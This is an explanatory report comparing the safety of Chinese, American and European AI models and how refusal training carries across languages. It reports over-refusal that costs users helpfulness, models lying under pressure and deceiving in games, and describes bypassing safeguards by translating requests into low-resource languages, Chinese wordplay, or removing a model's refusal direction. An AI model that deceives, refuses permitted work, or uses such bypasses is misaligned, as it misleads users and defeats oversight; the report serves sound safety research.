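However, the required tests use plain questions, and a model can refuse all of them and still be jailbroken, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro was. Political training can be just as easy to get around. If Kimi K2 Thinking agrees with 26% of the talking points in Chinese and only 7% in English, a user can avoid much of the effect by switching to English. Making a model withstand determined attackers may take expertise that the political results don't demonstrate.

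Regulation doesn't explain everything Chinese developers train their models to do. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, although the standard doesn't list cyberattacks among its 31 risks.

### Could training data explain it?

A model can learn a government's views without anyone intending to teach them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large open collection of web text for passages that matched state-scripted or state-selected news. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Most of the matching documents came from sites that weren't known news or government sites, so blocking official newspapers wouldn't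 remove them.

The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 2 additional training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

Commercial American models show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 was asked the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and human readers compared the answers after translation, without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the level expected by chance.

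This probably explains much of the language effect that Yang and colleagues found in Pixtral and Llama, since neither Mistral nor Meta has an obvious reason to promote Beijing's views. It could also explain part of the gap between Chinese and Western models, because Chinese developers may use more Chinese text, a possibility Yang and colleagues don't rule out.

If models learn the official account simply from their training data, state-aligned answers are weaker evidence of a developer's skill. Refusals are better evidence of deliberate training, because a model trained mostly on state media would probably give the state's view of a protest rather than apologise and decline to discuss it. Pan and Xu tested models through their APIs, so filters may have produced some of the refusals, but Yang and colleagues cite research that also found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1.

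Training data and regulation are also hard to separate in China. Under the national standard, companies are to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and to filter what remains. A company can therefore comply partly by choosing its model's training data. Decades of censorship had removed much of the critical material from the Chinese internet before AI companies started collecting text from it.

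### Slants in Western models

Western models have political leanings too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how positive the descriptions were. The results differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West, and between the six official UN languages. In *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found persistent US-centred biases in Western models and concluded that neither Chinese nor Western models work well across cultures.

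Yang and colleagues' test couldn't have detected such biases, because it measured only agreement with the Chinese government. Pixtral and Llama scored low on that measure, but they might repeat an American or European government's account of a war more often than Qwen does. Testing this would require a similar set of pictures on subjects sensitive for Western governments.

Western chatbots can also spread Beijing's claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 mostly Western chatbots on ten false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources available in each language.

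A slant can also come from a company's own decisions. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to its Grok chatbot that had steered it towards a particular political topic. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences among American models in their attitudes to progressive values. They also found that Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at an international market, so Chinese developers may be adapting to their customers as well as to the regulator.

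## Many developers under the same test

Most of the tests described so far covered models from one company or a handful of rivals, and each used its own requests and attacks. Comparing countries fairly requires running the same tests on many developers' models. Concordia AI has done this since 2025 through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

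### Concordia's risk index

The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, every model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability score comes from tasks such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The safety score comes from tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks and answers honestly. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, and is most concerned about models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In 2025 most of these were reasoning models, which were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

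A developer's risk index can therefore get worse even if its safety training stays just as good, because a stronger model with the same refusal rate can do more damage. So the index is a better guide to how dangerous a model is than to how careful its developer is.

In the year before the first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The companies' models followed very different paths:

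| Model family | Developer's country | Change in risk index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude | United States | Low and stable in all four areas |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | China | Rose early, then fell for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | China | Rose steeply for biological risks |
| Grok (xAI) | United States | Rose sharply for loss of control |

The two model families whose risk changed least are American, but so is one of the two whose risk rose most sharply. Better safeguards probably explain why risk fell at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, since companies seldom release models less capable than their old ones.

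The jailbreak results fit the same pattern. Concordia used a benchmark of 31 jailbreak methods, scored out of 100, with higher scores for stronger safeguards. About 40% of the models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families were consistently above 80, so other American developers fell short of that level just as the Chinese ones did.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version changed the tests or how the indices are calculated, part of the rise may come from those changes. But models also became much better at hacking between 2025 and 2026, and a large enough increase in ability would outweigh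 better safeguards.

Concordia works with some of the companies it monitors. DeepSeek paid for its assessment of V4 Pro, and three of the eight contributors to Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) are from Z.ai. The 2025 results put two American model families first, which doesn't look like favouritism.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares companies instead of models. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the categories they knew about, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each category, then averaged the six categories to get an overall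 score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Country | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
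| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. Since they come from the United States, China and Europe, the institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". That is true of the failures, but the four highest scores all went to American-owned companies.

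The index mainly grades what companies do and disclose, such as whether they publish tests of dangerous abilities, pay outsiders to find flaws, or protect employees who report problems. Only the category for current harms includes tests of how models behave. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive.

The assessment used a survey to try to fill some of the gaps, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't reply. The five companies that replied had an average score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Replying could raise a company's score, because it was one of the 37 indicators and let the company describe unpublished work. But companies with little safety work to describe also have less reason to reply. Replies could include unflattering information too. Z.ai, for example, disclosed that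 no outsiders had tested GLM-5 before release.

Another indicator in the index is how much safety research a company publishes. Using the index to test whether research makes companies safer would be partly circular, because Anthropic would score higher for its papers even if they had never improved a model.

The panel and the institute may have biases too. Only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, works in China, although the institute gave all of them a summary of Chinese regulations to help them judge Chinese companies fairly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, which may help explain why no company got better than a C+. But a strict standard lowers every company's grade and doesn't obviously favour one country.

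Publishing a safety framework, which earns credit in the index, is also a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would get only 54%.

### Differences between countries and within them

The index is convenient for checking how much of the variation between companies follows national borders. The averages are:

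United States: (2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01 + 1.32 + 0.65) ÷ 5 ≈ 1.78

China: (0.88 + 0.87 + 0.47) ÷ 3 = 0.74

Mistral is the only European-owned company in the comparison, so Europe's average is Mistral's score of 0.33, and there is no spread to measure.

The American average is 1.04 points above the Chinese average. The best and worst American companies are 2.01 points apart, almost twice that gap, while the three Chinese companies are all within only 0.41 points of each other.

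Comparing extremes with averages exaggerates the spread, so it's worth doing the calculation another way. Take the eight American and Chinese companies, measure how far each one is from their joint average of 1.39, square those distances and add them up. The total is 4.72. It splits into a part due to the difference between the two national averages and a part due to differences among companies from the same country:

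4.72 ≈ 2.04 + 2.68

Differences between countries account for about 43% of the variation. The other 57% or so is within countries, almost all of it among the American companies.

The difference between the countries is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight companies, only three give a total as low as that of the three Chinese companies. But the difference depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the American average falls to 1.33 and the gap shrinks from 1.04 to 0.59.

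How Google DeepMind is classified matters even more for Europe. If it counts as European because of its London headquarters, Europe's average rises from 0.33, the lowest, to 1.17, well above China's. The American average hardly changes, at 1.73.

The gap between the American and Chinese companies also varies a lot by category. Converted back to numbers, the American companies' letter grades average about 1.78 for risk assessment, which covers what companies report about their own testing, while all three Chinese companies get zero. The averages are close for current harms, the category that includes the models' behaviour, at about 1.48 for the American companies and 1.37 for the Chinese ones.

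The grades for current harms also reflect legal requirements and companies' records of serious incidents. Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content. Reviewers criticised xAI because users had generated sexual images of children with Grok, and Meta because of harm to young users. Judging the models' behaviour separately requires looking at the test scores.

### Refusals, honesty and deception

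The Future of Life Institute collected the same benchmark results for eight of the nine companies in May 2026. Meta's model was missing. The table shows six of the tests:

| Model | Weights | Resisting jailbreaks (higher is safer) | Refusing harmful requests (higher is safer) | Attacks on agents (lower is safer) | Hazardous virology (lower is safer) | Lying under pressure (lower is safer) | Deception in games (lower is safer) |
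|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.94 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 17.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.99 | 0.93 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 9.9 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 | 99.5 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 0.91 | 0.77 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 48.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.6-max | Closed | 0.99 | 0.86 | not tested | 99.5 | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.68 | 0.78 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 32.6 | 54.6 |
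| GLM-5.1 | Open | 0.80 | 0.94 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 15.8 | 56.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.47 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 58.6 | 66.1 |

MASK, the test of lying, is particularly relevant to alignment. It checks whether a model will contradict what it believes when pressured to. Sincere mistakes don't count as lies, so the test separates honesty from knowledge. The three Chinese models were slightly more honest than the four American ones, averaging 29.0 against 32.3 (lower is better). GLM-5.1 was the second most honest of the eight models, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini and Grok did worse than every Chinese model.

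The deception test uses 30 text-based games in which a model can deceive other characters to reach its goal. American and Chinese models have similar averages, 54.4 and 57.1, and only Mistral's model is far from the others. Another test measures needless harm in text adventure games, with lower scores meaning less harm. American models' scores range from 3.9 for Grok to 24.4 for GPT-5.5, and the only Chinese model outside that range is DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 26.2.

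AIR-Bench, the refusal test, gives models 5,694 requests based on government rules and company policies. Chinese models again did slightly better on average (0.86) than American models (0.83), and GLM-5.1 came first. Its high score may partly reflect over-refusal, since the test rewards refusals. On a separate test of the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, GLM-5.1 scored only 0.46, while the other seven models scored at least 0.75.

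American models were better at resisting jailbreaks (an average of 0.93 against 0.82) and attacks on agents. They also answered fewer hazardous questions about virology. The institute calls the virology score a refusal rate but counts lower scores as better, so 100 presumably means that the model refused none. The Chinese models all scored above 98, as did Gemini and Mistral Large 3. Claude and Grok scored less than half that.

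The same test may not work equally well for every model. Gemini scored zero on a test of social bias that requires answers to match exactly, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers. Its published average for that group of tests is correct only if it leaves out the zero. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on the same test, but its average includes that score, which lowers the average from about 0.8 to 0.67.

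The differences between companies seem to last beyond a single release. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, the source of the last four columns in the table. The older Claude Opus 4.5 was also the safest on that dashboard when it was new, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

Companies could also test each other's models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do this earlier in the year. Both companies already do well on most shared tests. An exchange between Anthropic and Z.ai, for example, would reveal more about national differences.

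### Does openness explain the difference?

All four American models in the table are closed, while two of the three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, are open-weight. A difference between the two countries' raw averages could therefore reflect openness as well as country. Alibaba's models help separate the two a little, because the company publishes the weights of many Qwen models but not those of its strongest ones.

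| Group | Models | Resisting jailbreaks (higher is safer) | Refusing harmful requests (higher is safer) | Hazardous virology (lower is safer) | Lying under pressure (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, closed | 4 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 67.4 | 32.3 |
| Chinese, closed | 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 99.5 | 38.5 |
| Chinese, open-weight | 2 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 99.2 | 24.2 |
| French, open-weight | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

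Among the closed models, Qwen3.6-max is within the American range on all four of these tests and ties with GPT-5.5 for first place in resisting jailbreaks. It did worse than every American model on deception in games, but only by about four points. These results don't suggest that a closed Chinese model has to be less safe than a closed American one.

Among the open-weight models, the Chinese ones did clearly better than Mistral's on three of the four tests and about as badly on virology. The set has no American open-weight model. In earlier tests by other groups, whether American open-weight models did better than Chinese ones depended on the American company. OpenAI's gpt-oss probably resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick resisted them much worse than Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

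Jailbreak scores correlate more strongly with whether a model is closed or open-weight than with its country of origin. The five closed models averaged 0.94 and the three open-weight ones 0.65, and every closed model did better than every open-weight one. That gap is almost three times as large as the one between American and Chinese models. Filters on the closed models may be part of the reason. The three open-weight models also come from different companies than the closed ones, so the gap may partly reflect differences between companies. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 also resisted most jailbreaks in XL-SafetyBench, which suggests that the company's training accounts for some of Qwen3.6-max's resistance.

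Openness makes almost no difference to honesty. The closed models averaged 33.5 on the lying test and the open-weight ones 35.7. This would make sense if filters caused much of the jailbreak gap, because a filter for dangerous content won't catch a lie about something harmless. Openness also can't explain Grok's poor result on attacks against agents, since Grok is closed and did about as badly as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

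Concordia's larger comparison in 2025 also found that open-weight and closed models were generally about equally safe, even though the most capable models were mostly closed. The exception was biology, where open-weight models had notably lower safety scores. These tests used the models as released, so they don't measure the extra risk that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals.

### What is left of a country effect

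The most likely real difference in behaviour between American and Chinese models is in how they answer biology questions. All three Chinese models answered nearly all of the hazardous virology questions, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions more often than American ones. The closed Qwen model answered as freely as the open-weight ones, so open weights alone don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the Chinese standard for generative AI doesn't explicitly require tests on biological weapons, so developers have less reason to train for them.

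But the American advantage in virology comes almost entirely from Anthropic and xAI. Without them, the American average rises from 67.4 to 91.8, close to the Chinese average of 99.3. Google's model answered almost everything, even though Google had no Chinese standard to comply with.

The pattern is similar for honesty, but in the opposite direction. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, American models average 51.1, much worse than the Chinese average of 29.0. American models don't lead across all these tests because the other American companies don't do as well as those two.

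The clearest national difference is in what companies disclose. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, and none of the five American ones did. This may already be changing, as DeepSeek published its policy on severe risks six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

All of these findings rest on very few developers. The behaviour tests cover four American companies, three Chinese and one French, but none from the Gulf, India or South Korea. The comparison of closed models includes only one from China, so if ByteDance or Tencent entered a closed model in the same tests, its result would make up half of the average for closed Chinese models.

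## How far safety training carries over to other languages

A model can behave differently depending on the language of the request. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so someone who writes in Hausa or Korean may get weaker protection than someone who writes in English.

In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, reports that the translated requests got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and less than 15% of the time in languages with plenty of text. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found some evidence that English safety training carried over, but concluded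 that developers still needed to do safety work in other languages directly.

### Refusal in later models

By 2025, the gap had narrowed for some languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 languages and tried them on three small open-weight models. The table shows how often each model complied.

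| Language | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | Gemma 2 9B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Seven other European languages | 2.3–9.1% | 8.7–16.1% | 1.0–2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

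A large supply of text in a language doesn't guarantee that safety training carries over to it. Llama and Qwen complied with more than a fifth of the requests in Japanese and Korean. Qwen, which Alibaba developed, also complied more often in Chinese than in English, so a model isn't necessarily safest in its developer's home language. Gemma had the lowest compliance rate in every language except Spanish, where Llama's was slightly lower, but Gemma still complied with more than half of the requests in Yoruba.

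Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have a similar weakness. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested it in January 2026 and estimated that it refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The size of the gap is uncertain. Faruna used only 14 requests per language and detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, which would miss a refusal written in Igala. The English requests were also blunt, while those in the West African languages often came with a historical or cultural pretext, so the difference in framing may explain part of the gap.

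None of these tests covers the most capable models of late 2026, but the industry still regards the problem as unsolved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

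### The refusal direction

To find out why refusals fail in some languages, researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model processes a prompt in successive layers, each of which produces a long list of activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Researchers average the points for many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

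refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

The result is a direction from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that English refusals depend heavily on this direction. Removing it from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse more.

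Cosine similarity measures whether two languages have the same refusal direction. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here is an example with invented numbers and only two dimensions:

| | Harmful average | Harmless average | Refusal direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Language B | (2.6, 4.8) | (2, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

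To get the cosine similarity, multiply the matching coordinates, add the results and divide by the product of the lengths:

(4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8) ÷ (5 × 1) = 4.8 ÷ 5 = 0.96

The two directions are almost the same, but the harmful and harmless averages are five units apart in English and only one unit apart in language B. If individual prompts are equally scattered around their averages in both languages, harmful and harmless prompts will overlap much more in language B, and the model will treat harmful requests as harmless more often.

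### A nearly universal direction

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. When they removed the refusal direction calculated from English prompts, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all of what the researchers call "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the models had previously refused reliably.

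Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The refusal directions in different languages were also roughly parallel, so models seem to use much the same mechanism to refuse in many languages.

Wang and colleagues think refusals fail in some languages because the model doesn't separate harmful prompts clearly enough from harmless ones. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when prompts are close to others in their own group and far from the other group. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English but 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese.

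That explanation is incomplete, because Yoruba had a silhouette score of 0.32 in Llama, higher than German's, although Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even when the cluster is too close to the harmless prompts. The silhouette score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse.

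### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova (October 2026) repeated the experiment with three more low-resource languages in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

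Ivanova then calculated a refusal direction from each language and removed it while the model answered requests in all four. The table gives the compliance rates.

| Language of the requests | No change | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
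| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions worked well across languages, but the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. The high rates in the bottom two rows are misleading, because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the largest increase that was possible. For the Bashkir direction and Bashkir requests, this gives:

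(72.2 − 87.9) ÷ (100 − 87.9) ≈ −1.30

The negative result means the model refused more often after its supposed refusal direction was removed. The Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik requests.

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from the languages with the weakest refusals don't reliably control refusal in any language. Still, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, or 63% of the possible increase, so it must overlap somewhat with the mechanism the model uses to refuse in other languages.

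The method may cause part of the failure. It relies on a difference in how the model reacts to harmful and harmless prompts, and a model that hardly ever refuses in Bashkir may not react very differently to the two. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01, but they were more similar in later layers.

Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful requests in those languages rarely trigger a refusal.

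The number of speakers doesn't explain these differences. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, yet the model refused much more often in Belarusian. Belarusian has more digital resources and is closely related to Russian, so it may benefit from what the model has learned in Russian. Tajik is similarly close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic, which may make it harder for a model to connect the two.

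These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian and was least confident about the Bashkir ones. Any answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, so a confused reply counts against the model even if it would help nobody.

### English safety training in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues looked for the English refusal direction in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They used versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with AfriqueQwen. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them with local expressions and references.

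Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English direction a model retained in each language. In the invented example above, language B's direction goes 0.96 units along the English direction, which is five units long, so the model retains 0.96 ÷ 5, or about 19%, of the English direction in language B. A negative figure means the language's harmful prompts differ from its harmless ones in a way partly opposite to English. The table gives the results for the corrected translations.

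| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10%. The rewritten requests gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main problem. Poor comprehension isn't always the cause either, since Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

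The researchers also estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of starting an answer with a standard refusal. The chance was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English direction, so the retained share does not reliably predict refusal.

Oppong and colleagues present these results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm. But they observed the models' activations without changing them, and acknowledge that this shows only a correlation. The table also covers only one layer, and Ivanova's results suggest that some languages have their strongest refusal signal in other layers. Finally, the models split Amharic words into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted.

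### When safety and language are entangled

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found that adjusting the parts of a model that deal with harm, as developers might do to repair weak refusals, can also affect which language the model uses. They studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi.

The study's main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many simpler features. Some features predicted that an answer would be harmful, and others identified the language of the prompt. In the last third of the layers, the average similarity between these two groups was about 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma.

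The researchers then suppressed five features linked to harmful answers to Hindi requests. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also became much less likely to answer in Hindi. 76% of Llama's answers and 79% of Qwen's were still highly fluent, compared with 95% of Gemma's. In another experiment, they replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones. The share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, while Llama's hardly changed.

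So a safety repair that works in one model could make another switch languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest measuring the overlap between features before attempting one.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that English had the least in common with the other languages. This seems to conflict with the success of Wang and colleagues' English direction, but Wang and colleagues compared averages over all of a model's activations, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the five most informative features for each language. The averages could point the same way even if those features differ.

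### Training the shared pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to strengthen the parts of a model that it already uses to refuse requests in several languages. They identified neurons that are important when a model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers ordinary ones, then traced connections between these neurons across layers, which they call safety pathways. They looked for pathways that the model uses in both English and other languages. Disabling these shared pathways in Llama raised the average attack success rate from 31% to 53%, while disabling the same number of random pathways made almost no difference.

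For training, the researchers translated harmful requests and suitable refusals from English. They updated only the safety pathways, which contain 0.46% of Gemma's parameters and 0.71% of Llama's. The table shows attack success rates on one of their two benchmarks.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma 2 9B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
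| Chinese | 1.2% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Korean | 5.0% | 0.4% | 19.2% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 6.7% | 0.6% | 40.1% | 2.1% |
| Swahili | 5.2% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 1.4% |

On the harder benchmark, Llama's rate in Bengali fell from 49.5% to 10.8%. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

Most of the improvement probably came from the translated examples. When Miao and colleagues trained random pathways of the same size, Llama's average rate on the easier benchmark still fell from 20.9% to 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for the chosen pathways. On the harder one, it fell from 31.9% to 9.0% with random pathways and to 5.0% with the chosen ones. Choosing the right parameters helped, but a developer could get much of the benefit from translated data and ordinary training.

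An earlier method, *MPO* (2025), had also made large improvements. The model's preference for safe answers over unsafe ones was weaker in low-resource languages, and MPO trains the model to strengthen it. In Miao and colleagues' tests, MPO reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama to 7.1% in Bengali and 5.4% in Swahili.

Some protection spread to languages that weren't in the safety training. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma several times, leaving out a different language each time. On the harder benchmark, the average rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Korean improved from 10.2% to 1.9%, but Bengali only from 13.0% to 7.3%. Gemma was already fairly safe in these languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language like Yoruba would improve as much without safety examples of its own.

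### Less helpful answers outside English

More safety training can make models refuse harmless requests and give less helpful answers to others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured these effects in English, Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. They used larger models than most of the other studies: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B.

The study compared each model with a copy whose refusal mechanism had been removed. Both versions answered harmless questions that could look dangerous, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is the percentage of questions for which it picked the copy's answer. If that were 40% in Korean and 30% in English, the safety cost would be 10 percentage points higher for Korean users.

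In most of the other languages, safeguards reduced helpfulness more than they did in English, and in many they also gave less protection from harmful requests. Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty. In most of the models, Chinese users got about the same protection as English users but lost more helpfulness. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to respond.

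Refusals caused most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the models usually answered, but their answers were often less practical or less complete than the copy's. Counting refusals would miss this. A company that tries to protect Korean users just by making its model more cautious could therefore make the model worse for people who never ask for anything harmful.

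### Wordplay and local knowledge

Tests translated from English miss some failures. Chinese internet users disguise sensitive words in many ways, such as by replacing characters with others that sound or look similar. A Chinese reader can still understand the sentence, but a safeguard that relies on familiar wording may not catch the disguised word.

*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small Chinese models on harmful requests disguised with Chinese wordplay. Attack success rates ranged from 31% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 47% for MiniCPM4-0.5B. The models' developers work in Chinese and have plenty of Chinese text, but these advantages weren't enough to prevent these failures. The overall rates don't show how much the wordplay contributed, because small models can also fail on plainly worded requests.

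The models did worst on adult content, where attacks succeeded 53% to 77% of the time, and best on privacy, where 5% to 14% succeeded. On public and political safety, 32% to 43% succeeded. Chinese law requires developers to control political content, but their models' training evidently doesn't cover every way of writing about it.

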